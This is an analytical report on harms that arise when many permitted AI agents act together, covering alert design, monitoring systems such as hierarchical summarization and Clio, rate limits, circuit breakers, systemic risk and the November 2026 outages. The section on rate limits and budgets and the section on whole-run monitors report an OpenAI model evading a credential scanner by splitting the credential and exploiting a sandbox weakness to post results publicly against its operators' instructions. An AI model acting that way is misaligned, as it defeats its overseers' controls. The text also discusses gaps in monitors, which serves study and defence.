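Operators often set an alert to compare current activity with the recent past, because a fixed threshold would need constant adjustment as a service grows. Suppose the retailer's alert goes off when this week's traffic is more than 50% above the average of the previous four weeks. At first there are 200 price-checkers, and their number grows by 10% a week. Each week's traffic is then about 26% above the four-week average, so the alert never goes off. After about 45 weeks there are 15,000 price-checkers, and the server fails. Any steady growth slower than about 18% a week would also fail to set off the alert.

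A sudden change can also escape detection if nobody acts on it quickly. When the update raises rents by 10 dollars, the new rents are above the recent average until the comparison period contains only rents set after the update. The higher level then looks normal. An alert that compares rents with a fixed reference, such as rents in the year before the update, would avoid this, but after a few years inflation and new buildings would also trigger it.

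The retailer could add a fixed alert at 40 requests per second because it knows its server can handle 50. Many other harms have no known limit of this kind. For example, an analyst can measure how many job applicants get no interviews anywhere, but has no obvious number at which to raise an alarm.

Other alerts flag particular violations. Guard models are classifiers that read a policy and judge whether a message or action is safe. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that they are often limited to their list of categories. The guard models in its experiments had no category for failures caused by prompt injection, in which outside text gives an agent unwanted instructions. Developers can add one, but a category for overload would not help a guard model that judges requests one at a time.

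### What per-action monitors do catch

Per-action monitors remain useful against harms that a single action reveals, such as deleting a folder or sending a harassing message. They can also stop a dangerous command before it runs, if they recognise it. A monitor that tracks totals can usually detect harm only after some of it has built up.

Some aggregate harms, such as the failure of the retailer's website, are obvious without monitoring agents. But the retailer still needs to know who is sending the traffic, and to have some warning before the website fails.

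How much warning the retailer gets depends on what it measures. If the number of price-checkers keeps growing by 10% a week and there are no other visitors, an alert set at 40 requests per second goes off about 16 days before the server reaches its limit. An alert on slow pages gives less warning. By the queue formula, the average response time reaches 0.2 seconds about eight days before the limit and one second only a day and a half before. With two weeks' warning, the retailer could rent another server or contact the makers of a popular shopping app. But if the makers turned on price-checking for all the app's users overnight, and the number of agents jumped from 5,000 to 20,000, the traffic would pass the alert threshold and the server's limit on the same morning.

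## What limits and wider monitoring can do

Some developers have begun to use aggregate monitors, which look for patterns across many actions, users or agents. An alert is useful only if the monitor measures the right thing and someone has time to respond. Operators can also set limits that take effect automatically, even if nobody has noticed a pattern.

### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. One difficulty was that some misuse looks harmless one action at a time. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site, but may also be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic looks for such patterns in four steps:

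1. A language model summarises each interaction. The original can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (fragments of words) and include images. The summary takes a few hundred tokens and records what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It cites the interactions that best illustrate each point.
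3. The model assigns the report to a tier of harm, using written descriptions and examples of each tier. The tier helps to decide which reports people review.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

The summaries let a monitor examine many interactions together. If 500 interactions contain 200,000 tokens each, they total 100 million tokens, but 500 summaries of 300 tokens each total only 150,000. A report on a user could then show that they had asked for 400 clicks on the same advertisement, even if a classifier that scores each click separately would have passed them all.

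The monitor can also find harms that its instructions do not specifically cover. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour Anthropic found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. Sumers and colleagues say the reports on overall usage were also highly reliable, but give no figure. Anthropic was evaluating its own system, and it measured completeness one interaction at a time. A summary could describe a shopper tracking the price of a refrigerator but omit the retailer's address and the five-minute interval between checks. A reviewer might reasonably call that summary complete, but nobody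 could calculate the load on the retailer's server from 20,000 like it.

Grouping summaries by user also hides the problem, because each shopper's report would describe one agent doing something sensible. Anthropic could group the summaries by website instead. At 500 summaries per report, the price-checkers' summaries would fill 40 reports, which another round of summarising could combine. But Anthropic's records cover only its own models. If the shoppers were divided equally among four vendors, each vendor would see 5,000 agents sending about 17 requests a second, a third of what the retailer's server can handle.

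### Patterns across users

Anthropic's Clio analyses conversations from many users together (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarises the topic of each conversation. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers into clusters. Another model gives each cluster a title and description. An analyst can then see which clusters are large or growing quickly, without knowing beforehand what to look for.

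In a test on 19,476 invented chats, Clio matched them to the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Clio also helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that was using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. This is evidence that looking across many conversations can reveal patterns that don't show in single ones, although the spam was deliberate misuse.

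The price-checkers would probably appear in Clio as a growing cluster about tracking prices, but Clio's privacy rules would hide the retailer. Tamkin and colleagues treat information as private if it could identify a specific organisation, such as a business with 15 staff, and they instruct the models to leave it out. An analyst might learn that price-tracking had tripled but not that one small shop was receiving all the traffic.

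Clio also discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, so it could miss one operator running a thousand agents on a single account. A report on that account would be more likely to reveal the agents, so it makes sense for Anthropic to use both systems. The published usage results leave out business customers and everyone who connects to Claude through its API, a common way to run agents.

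Privacy is the main objection to this kind of monitoring. Anthropic's audit of 5,000 conversations found no clusters containing private data, but ordinary conversations don't show what an attacker could do. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding their own chats, and recovered medical details from up to 65% of the invented chats they targeted. They report that Anthropic opened Clio to some outside researchers in August 2026, after an independent audit failed to identify any users. They object that that audit did not consider whether those researchers, or people the researchers know, might plant conversations.

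They doubt that any set of informal safeguards will be enough without a mathematical guarantee. Such a guarantee is hard to apply to Clio, because its output is written text, but much easier to apply to a count. Suppose a vendor publishes how many users' agents visit a particular website, and adds enough noise to satisfy differential privacy with an ε of 0.1. The published number will typically be off by about ten, which hardly matters if the true number is 20,000. So when a harm depends on a known total, a vendor may be able to detect it without anyone reading or summarising conversations.

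### Whole runs and networks of agents

Other monitors follow a single agent through a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that the company built after an internal model repeatedly worked around its restrictions. In one case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces that the scanner would not recognise. The new monitor examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user decides whether the agent may continue.

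OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a few situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but gives no figures. It judged all the missed actions to be low-severity. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt legitimate work less often.

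A monitor of this kind could detect an agent that answers the same five emails every half hour. It would not connect the two pay reports if the agent published them in sessions a month apart, and it would find nothing wrong with any of the price-checkers.

Reid and colleagues describe a proposal by Tomašev and colleagues to map which agents influence which. An analyst would then look for capabilities concentrated in the network as a whole, even if no single agent has them. Such a map should work best for agents that exchange messages. The price-checkers never communicate, so they would appear unconnected unless the map also included the server they share. Reid and colleagues add that the infrastructure for this kind of monitoring doesn't yet exist on the open internet.

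*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence on summarising. The researchers gave agents harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall, and measured how many a monitor recognised as harmful. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was both the agent and the monitor, it recognised 75% of the tasks if it could read the agent's reasoning and 64% if it saw only the actions. From the actions alone, for example, copying a folder of photographs looks like a backup even when the agent is stealing them.

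Anthropic's summarising method raised the detection rate by 3.9 percentage points, or about two more tasks out of 52. Another version of the paper reports a gain of up to 13% and an average accuracy of 77% instead of 72%, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The detection rate also does not count false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every task would score 100%. Every task was malicious by itself, so the study, like the evaluations by Anthropic and OpenAI, did not measure whether a monitor can detect aggregate harm from well-behaved agents.

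### When every agent obeys its cap

Limits don't depend on recognising harm or judging anyone's intentions. Besides rate limits, operators can set budgets, which cap the total that an agent can use or spend. Separate caps guarantee a safe total only if:

number of agents × cap per agent ≤ shared capacity

Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily pool of API credits, which pay for use of an outside service. Suppose 40 agents share 100,000 credits a day, and each may use up to 5,000. On an ordinary day each agent uses 2,000, or 80,000 in total. At the end of the quarter, each has more work and needs 4,000, or 160,000 in total. If they use credits at a steady rate, the pool is empty after 15 hours, when each agent has used only half its allowance, and all of them stop work for the rest of the day.

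A cap of 2,500 credits per agent would prevent this, since 40 × 2,500 is 100,000. But it would waste credits when some agents need more than others. If 30 agents need 1,000 credits each and ten need 7,000, the pool can supply all of them. Under the cap, the ten busy agents would have to stop at 2,500 each, and 45,000 credits would go unused.

A shared quota avoids the waste because software offers every agent an equal share of the pool, then divides whatever the light users don't need among the others. In this case, every agent would get what it needed. If all 40 needed 4,000, each would get 2,500 and could start with its most urgent work. The software has to know how much each agent needs, which is easy if one company runs them all and difficult if the agents belong to strangers.

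Asking agents to voluntarily use less of a shared resource is unreliable. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a simulation in which language models shared resources such as a fishery. Models given neutral instructions usually exhausted the resource quickly, even though they could have used it sustainably. An organisation that tells its agents to hold back may also leave more for its competitors.

### Rate limits and budgets

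Rate limits reduce the harm from volume and speed. Engineers can measure a server's capacity and set the limit somewhat below it. Where there is no obvious capacity, an operator can look at past use and choose a level that well-behaved agents seldom exceed. Even then, if 1% of 20,000 agents reach the limit on a given day, 200 agents stop doing something that their users legitimately wanted.

A budget limits the damage even if nobody notices a problem for hours. The 500 hotel-booking agents placed 60,000 holds in the 20 minutes before their company stopped them. If each agent could have only 40 holds open at once, together they could have at most 20,000. An agent booking rooms for a wedding with 60 guests would have to ask for a higher budget.

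Software outside the agent should enforce these limits, because an agent may treat a limit as an obstacle. OpenAI reports that its earlier models usually stopped at a restriction, but the long-running model often kept trying. Although its operators had told it to post some results only to an internal chat service, it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment to post them publicly. A well-behaved agent would not do that, but it might look for the same information on another site and move the load there.

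Rate limits and budgets don't prevent a few actions from causing harm together. The confidential contract leaked through two emails, and a limit low enough to stop the second would have made email useless.

### Random waits before a retry

Agents can overload a server simply by acting at the same moment. Suppose 10,000 agents lose their connection together and all try again exactly one minute later. The server can process 100 requests a second and already receives 50. If each agent instead waits for a random time within a longer window, the retries spread out. The window must satisfy:

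length of window > number of agents / spare capacity

Here the window has to be longer than 10,000 / 50, or 200 seconds. A 400-second window would produce about 25 retries a second, leaving room for retries that cluster by chance. The average wait would be 200 seconds, which a shopper would hardly notice but a hospital might not accept.

Random waits spread requests out but don't reduce their number. In the earlier outage that outlasted its cause, retries tripled the load from 80 to 240 requests a second, and random waits would leave the average at 240. If the software held retries to 10% of new requests, the load could not exceed 88 a second, and the server would clear its backlog in a little over a minute. But during a brief fault, some requests would fail that a retry could have completed.

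### Circuit breakers and delays

A circuit breaker automatically halts activity when a total or rate passes a threshold, as the five-second trading pause did in the flash crash. It is therefore useful when effects build up faster than people can respond, or when many agents act alike. Reid and colleagues suggest responding to excessive use of a shared resource in stages, from a slowdown to a pause of the whole system.

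Suppose the bank with cash for 300 transfers a day pauses them after 250 and carries the rest over. On the day 1,100 savings agents try to move money, the bank stays open and completes the last transfers four days later, so those customers lose four days of better interest. But if the agents know about the threshold, each has a reason to move money before the others, which could cause the rush the bank fears. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the threshold secret so that agents can't game it, although this makes it harder for honest customers to plan.

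A threshold that is too low causes needless stops. Suppose a system checks its traffic every minute, and the readings are independent and follow a bell curve. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean would halt the system by chance about twice a day. At five standard deviations, a false halt would occur about once in six and a half years, but a real problem would have to grow larger before it triggered a halt. Real traffic has more extreme peaks than a bell curve predicts, so engineers usually need to check a threshold against past records.

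Exchanges and marketplaces can also delay each transaction after an agent decides to make it. This slows feedback and gives people time to intervene. But the delay affects every transaction, while a circuit breaker interrupts legitimate users only when it triggers.

### Charges and staged release

A charge makes an operator pay some of the cost that its agent imposes on others. If the retailer charged a hundredth of a cent per page load, a shopper whose agent checked every five minutes would pay about three cents a day, and one whose agent checked hourly would pay about a quarter of a cent. If all 20,000 agents kept checking every five minutes, the retailer would collect $576 a day towards a larger server.

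Ideally, the charge would equal the harm that one more request does to other people. That harm rises quickly as a server gets busy. In the earlier queue calculation, an additional request caused about 2,400 times as much delay to others at 99 requests a second as at 50. A fixed price would be too high at quiet times or too low at busy ones. Charges also affect people with little money first, which is a serious objection for courts and public services. Charging for requests would do little about high kettle prices, because sellers would still profit from keeping them high.

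In a staged release, a developer gives a new feature to a few users, watches the effects and then expands access. This is useful when a developer can't predict the combined effect of its agents. Suppose the makers of a shopping app have 5,000 price-checkers running and add another 15,000 at 1,000 a day instead of overnight. The retailer's alert at 40 requests per second goes off after seven days, three days before the server reaches its limit, but the last users wait 15 days for the feature.

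Users who don't yet have a feature also serve as a comparison group, which was missing when every rent-setting agent received the update at once. OpenAI used a form of staged release for its long-running model. When unwanted behaviour appeared during limited internal use, the company paused access, added safeguards and then restored access to a limited group. But a small trial can miss a harm that begins only at a large scale, such as the failure of the retailer's server.

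The calculations for all these limits assume that agents respond in a simple way. Reid and colleagues base their case for quotas on older research into fisheries and other shared resources, and don't report any measured effect of quotas or circuit breakers on language-model agents. The closest evidence is the work on collusion that Pierucci and colleagues cite in favour of software-enforced rules. A trial of rate limits would have to count both the requests that the limit stopped and those that agents sent elsewhere after reaching it.

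### Who is able to set a limit

Even a sensible limit helps only if someone has the authority to apply it to all the agents. Reid and colleagues divide systems into three tiers by the rules their agents share.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example | Who can limit the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | 40 agents sharing API credits | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under shared rules | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace | The body that runs the marketplace |
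| Open environments | Nobody governs them all | 20,000 price-checkers | The retailer, but only on its own server |

When one company governs all the agents, it can combine their records, give them a shared budget and switch them all off. It could have compared the instructions of the two agents that leaked the contract. The main difficulty is knowing which totals and combinations to check.

Federated governance needs an agreement between the participants and some shared infrastructure. The Australian government's summary of the work by Reid and colleagues compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because they share a framework. A marketplace could require sellers to provide monitoring data, then use it to look for prices that rise together and suspend the agents responsible. Providing the data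 has to be compulsory, since sellers that profit from high prices have little reason to report themselves.

In open environments, each party can protect only what it controls. The retailer can refuse requests once its server receives 45 a second, which keeps the site running but turns away some customers as well as agents. A tenant whose rent rises by 10 dollars has no similar defence. An organisation can restrict its own agents to narrow tasks, but not anyone else's.

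Circuit breakers that work across several platforms would help, and most of the technical parts already exist. According to Reid and colleagues, the operators have no forum to agree on them and no legal protection for acting together. It is unclear, for example, what would protect an operator that halted a widely used service and interrupted thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong.

Governments can move a system between tiers by giving someone authority over the total. A change of supplier can do this too, for example if all 20,000 shoppers switch to one company's app.

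### Telling agents apart

Limits for each user work only if a service can tell which agents belong to whom. Suppose ten users have one account each and equal shares of a service, so each gets 10%. If one of them uses ten accounts instead of one, there are 19 accounts, and that user gets ten nineteenths of the service, or 53%. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. It also weakens monitors that group activity by account. A charge per request is harder to evade, because a user pays the same for a given number of requests whether they come from one account or ten.

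Reid and colleagues propose tying each agent to a verified person or organisation. Each person would get only one basic credential, and all their agents' identities would derive from it. A service could then add up the requests from every agent with the same owner. Statistical methods can also help find accounts that behave suspiciously alike, but well-behaved agents on the same model may look like one user's false accounts.

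Verifying identity raises a privacy problem. Proof that somebody is a distinct person often relies on state documents, phone numbers or bank cards, and an identity that stays with an agent could let websites track its owner. Cryptography can reduce this risk by letting an agent prove one fact without revealing others. In principle, an agent can already show that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its owner's balance. A similar proof might show that its owner still has quota left.

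Parts of such a system exist. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks involved recognise that an agent made a purchase. Reid and colleagues report that technical standards for agents' credentials are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central authority. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for agents that run for months.

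Knowing who owns each agent would be less useful against the price-checkers, because the retailer would still have to decide how to divide 50 requests per second among 20,000 people.

### Sharing reports of incidents

An organisation that discovers a problem can warn others before it affects them. Reid and colleagues suggest that participants in a shared system should have to report incidents to one another, and that organisations in open environments could agree to do so voluntarily. For example, a hotel chain that had received too many automated holds could describe the pattern to other hotels and the makers of booking agents.

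Competition law makes this harder for the letting companies, because a report that agents raised rents by 10 dollars after an update would reveal current prices to rivals. Each company could instead send its signals to an independent body, as in the earlier example of pooling weak evidence. That body could publish only the combined result, after a delay. Whether this would be legal depends on the country and on how much a company could infer about its rivals from the result.

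Incident reports also depend on somebody recognising an incident, and hardly any of the letting companies could have done that alone. To detect harms like this, companies would need to share routine totals even when nothing seems wrong, accepting the cost and the privacy risk before knowing whether there was any harm to find.

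## How serious the harm can become

Most of the harms described so far are limited, such as a small shop's website failing or 10,000 tenants each paying ten dollars a month too much. Permitted actions could do far more damage if they disabled something people can't do without, or if many limited harms gradually weakened a society's ability to recover. Researchers disagree about how likely either outcome is.

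### When a failure becomes a catastrophe

A failure is more likely to become catastrophic if many people depend on the same system, they have few substitutes, the effects build faster than anyone can correct them, and some of the damage is permanent. The price-checkers may overload the retailer's server before anyone can react, but customers can buy a refrigerator elsewhere, and the shop can reopen the next day.

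Substitutes help only if they have spare capacity. Suppose N suppliers share the demand for a service equally, and each uses a fraction u of its capacity. If one fails and its customers move to the others, each remaining supplier needs this fraction of its capacity:

u × N / (N − 1)

If five suppliers each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other four can take on its load by running at 75%, and the service continues. If there are only two suppliers, the remaining one would need to run at 120%, so it fails too.

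| Condition | Small retailer's website | Government bond market | Electricity grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people depend on it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Few substitutes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effects outrun correction | Sometimes | Sometimes, though a central bank can step in | Yes, within seconds |
| Permanent damage | Lost sales | Bankruptcies and lost jobs | Deaths |

Darius and colleagues distinguish sudden systemic failures, such as a widespread blackout caused by a mistake in an AI-run grid, from slow erosion, such as the effect of recommendation algorithms on political polarisation. Most of the evidence about sudden failures comes from financial markets and electricity grids.

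### Financial markets

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, published *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system*. The committee warned that firms with AI-based trading strategies could take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. Companies might then find it harder or more expensive to borrow, so the harm would spread beyond the traders.

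Britain had a similar crisis in September 2022, though it didn't involve AI agents. Many pension funds used strategies that required them to hand over more collateral whenever government bonds lost value. When bond prices fell sharply, the funds sold bonds to raise cash. Each fund was meeting its obligations, but their sales lowered the price further, and lenders demanded still more collateral. The Bank of England stopped the cycle by buying £19.3 billion of bonds in just over two weeks. It could do so because it noticed the problem within days and had the unusual advantage of being able to create money.

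AI agents still had little independent control in finance when the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British firms in 2024. About 75% of the firms used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The supply of models was somewhat concentrated, with the three most common suppliers making up 44% of all those that firms named. These figures predate most of today's agents.

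Officials have been slow to replace them with better ones. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked data. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach and called for stress tests designed around AI. Such a test might simulate most firms' models selling the same bonds on the same morning. Until regulators run one, the committee's warning about correlated trading rests on theory and on episodes like the one in 2022.

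### Electricity grids

In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused six brief voltage disturbances in 82 seconds. Many data centres in the area had equipment that switched them to backup power after three such disturbances within a minute. About 1,500 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid almost at once, and staff had to reconnect much of it by hand. In a January 2025 review of the incident, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, noted that operators had traditionally planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not of that much demand.

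Each data centre was sensibly protecting its own machines, and the grid survived. AI agents could cause a similar drop in demand without a fault on a line. If 200,000 electric cars each draw 7 kilowatts, the agents that manage their charging control 1,400 megawatts. Each agent is allowed to stop charging when the price rises. If they all stop in the same second, the grid loses nearly as much demand as it did in Virginia.

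A blackout hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. That October, an expert panel of European grid operators reported that rising voltage had led power plants to disconnect. Some of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and more plants disconnected. The grid collapsed within about half a minute of the first large disconnections, too fast for a person to intervene. Operators restored the transmission network in Portugal shortly after midnight and in Spain at about four in the morning. The blackout still caused permanent harm, as three members of a family in Galicia died, apparently from generator fumes.

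The Spanish government's investigation found that some plants disconnected when they should not have, so the blackout was not purely a case of machines following their rules. It still meets all four conditions for a severe failure, though it ended within a day. A longer blackout would be far worse, because hospitals would run out of generator fuel and water pumps would stop.

No AI agents caused either event, so they are evidence about how fragile grids are, not about how agents would behave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses interacting agents mainly as a reliability problem. It warns that groups of agents can fail in additional ways, for example when one agent's error spreads to others. It treats loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, as a separate risk and notes wide disagreement about how likely it is. The report supports concern about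 cascading failures, but it does not estimate how often well-behaved agents would cause a catastrophe.

### Small disruptions that accumulate

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, doesn't require one decisive event such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she describes an accumulative route with roughly these steps:

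1. AI contributes to many limited harms, including manipulation, insecure software, surveillance and economic disruption. Researchers have documented examples of each.
2. The harms make one another worse. People who no longer trust official information, for instance, are harder to warn during a cyberattack. This is plausible, but the evidence covers particular pairs of harms and not the whole set.
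3. Together they weaken society's ability to recover faster than people can restore it. This is conjecture.
4. A shock that society would once have survived then causes an irreversible collapse. Some lakes and fisheries have collapsed abruptly after years of gradual stress, but applying the pattern to a whole civilisation is also conjecture.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the speed of repair. Suppose a country's capacity to cope with a shock, in the form of spare staff, savings and public trust, starts at 100. Disruptions remove 5 points a month, and each month people restore 10% of whatever is missing. The loss stops growing when damage and repair balance:

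lasting loss = monthly damage / share repaired each month = 5 / 0.10 = 50

The country's capacity levels off at 50, so a shock of 60 that it would once have absorbed now overwhelms it. If people restored 25% of the lost capacity each month, the lasting loss would be only 20. But if the disruptions also slowed repair to 5% a month, the loss would grow towards 100 and leave almost no capacity. Kasirzadeh's conclusion therefore depends on the harms interfering with recovery, not just on there being many of them. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real society.

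Much of her scenario also involves people who use AI to attack or deceive others, including through cyberattacks on electricity grids. Agents that keep to their permissions could add to the strain by filling courts with claims or raising rents.

### Losing influence to agents that work well

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is closer to this report's subject because it describes harm that doesn't require any agent to misbehave. A company might replace its accountants with agents that do the job well for less money, and a ministry might do the same with its clerks. Each decision is reasonable and each agent does what its operator wants, but the researchers argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as a result.

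| Step in the argument | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation | Historical evidence, though scholars dispute how strong the effect is |
| Competition pushes institutions to replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better | Evidence for some tasks, and conjecture for most work |
| As institutions need people less, strikes, votes and consumer choices lose force | Conjecture, supported by analogy |
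| Lost influence in one area makes it harder to resist losses elsewhere | Conjecture |
| People eventually cannot regain their influence | Conjecture |

The main analogy is with states that depend on oil revenue, some of which have been less responsive to their citizens. A government that raises four fifths of its revenue from taxes on wages loses a lot of money if workers strike. If it raised the same share from automated companies, it could ignore a strike for much longer. But Norway has large oil revenues and a healthy democracy, so dependence on citizens' taxes isn't the only thing that keeps a government responsive. Norway's institutions were also strong before it found oil, and most countries would likewise have their institutions in place before advanced AI arrived.

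In a direct reply to the paper, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that this failure is plausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system follow its designers' intentions, because people who saw their influence slipping could ask such systems for advice and have them act on their behalf. In a follow-up essay, Kulveit objected that such replies tend to shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if citizens rely on the state to protect them, somebody still has to explain why the state would keep doing so once it no longer needs them.

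The disagreement is about whether people with good AI advisers could act together. Even with perfect advice, no single shopper could keep the retailer's website working. Shared rules would solve that problem, but people would need enough political influence to get them adopted.

### Why people might correct the harm in time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption of rapid change behind many forecasts of catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a new capability changes society only after companies build products with it and organisations restructure their work around it, which they expect to take decades. They argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, power companies and regulators demand reliability. People would then have time to learn from early failures. They still take harms such as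 inequality and concentrated power seriously, and recommend making institutions more resilient rather than trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands.

Past failures give some support to the view that large harms can be contained and their causes fixed. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares uncontrollably, losing the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Investors rescued the firm, and the stock market carried on. Large, sudden harms also attract investigators, who often find something to fix. After the flash crash of 2010, for example, regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares.

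A lack of past catastrophes is still weak evidence that rare ones won't happen. If none of 50 large automated failures had been catastrophic, the chance that the next one would be could be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three (a 95% upper confidence bound). This estimate assumes that future failures will resemble past ones, which they may not if agents connect systems that used to be separate.

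Correction also requires somebody to notice a harm and agree that it is one. Tenants who pay ten dollars too much may never find out. Großmann adds that the widespread use of AI may change people's values, for instance by making them more willing to let AI systems act for them. People who gradually come to accept decisions by agents may no longer object to a loss of influence that they would have resisted ten years earlier. Some of that change could be reasonable, as when people learn to trust a technology that has proved reliable, so it would be hard to say when correction had failed.

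The adaptation argument is therefore most convincing for harms that are sudden, visible and survivable, such as a crash in share prices. It is less convincing for gradual disempowerment, because the people who would have to correct the problem are the ones losing influence.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, several large systems in the United States failed within five days, and some officials and commentators suspected AI. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 12 November. The next afternoon, the government halted flight departures nationwide for more than four hours after communications failed at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control. Customers of several banks reported problems on 16 November.

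That evening, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed technology expert blamed AI programs that rewrite code and overwhelm older systems. Mullin offered no technical evidence and identified no such program, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026). Three days earlier, he had told reporters there was "zero evidence" that a cyberattack or superintelligence had caused the flight stoppage, according to The Signal's *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 5 hours* (2026).

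Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026) called the theory "especially convincing" because the FAA had greatly expanded SMART, an AI system for managing air routes, three days before the stoppage. Timing alone is weak evidence. If an agency makes a large AI-related change every two weeks, an unrelated failure has about a 21% chance (3 in 14) of happening within three days after one. The contractor behind SMART denied that its system was responsible, according to WOKV's *FAA issues rare nationwide ground stop; no indication of 'nefarious attack'*. The rollout does count somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor, though, because by Townhall's dates an AI system went from first use to a major expansion in air traffic control in less than two months.

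Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the company's gateway servers, which pass traffic to its services. The defect took effect when maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft describes that combination as normally within its operating limits. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that the faulty change had run worldwide for more than three months, and that load tests had missed it because they focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores.

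When servers stopped responding, software automatically sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the affected gateway servers were unresponsive at the worst point. The remaining fifth would have needed to carry five times their normal share to handle the usual load. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause. JPMorgan Chase told Townhall that a software bug had caused its trouble and had affected only other banks' transactions with it.

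The FAA's failure began during the installation of a router in Arkansas. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the FAA found that roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds had destabilised its ageing equipment. The instability spread across 17 of the FAA's 22 regional centres for high-altitude flights. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the stoppage did not directly cause all of them.

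The organisations involved still disagreed about the cause in early December. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, said two types of router were incompatible, while the maker of the new router said the device had worked as the installer configured it, according to WPXI's *FAA leader to face Congress*, an Associated Press report. The head of the FAA told a House committee that a technician's first attempt had failed and that the technician had forced the second one through, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the Senate that the contractor had misconfigured the router and that the router itself was not defective. He added that L3Harris had not yet handed over its logs, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*.

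Each company has a reason to blame someone else, so their accounts deserve some suspicion. But none of the accounts involves AI, and Mullin's theory had no named source or identified program behind it. Based on the evidence published by early December, ordinary technical faults are a much better explanation.

The outages looked like the work of AI agents because overload, feedback and unlucky combinations can occur in any large automated system. An investigator therefore can't infer from a failure's speed or the way it spread that agents caused it. Investigators could also mistake harm caused by well-behaved agents for an ordinary surge in demand. Investigators of the FAA outage had a known location, a few companies and the attention of Congress, and they were still arguing after almost three weeks. Investigating 20,000 agents that belonged to 20,000 people would be harder.

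Neither failure did lasting damage to the systems. Officials accepted thousands of cancelled flights to keep aircraft safe, and Microsoft eventually delivered all the delayed email. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), an existing mechanism for containing failures had not worked, and Microsoft now plans to divide its gateway capacity into smaller zones so that a failure spreads less far.

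The FAA also had a warning in 2009, when a network outage delayed 820 flights. Hanson reports that a government inspector traced the outage to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, later part of L3Harris. If Duffy's account is right, a similar mistake 17 years later stopped departures across the country.
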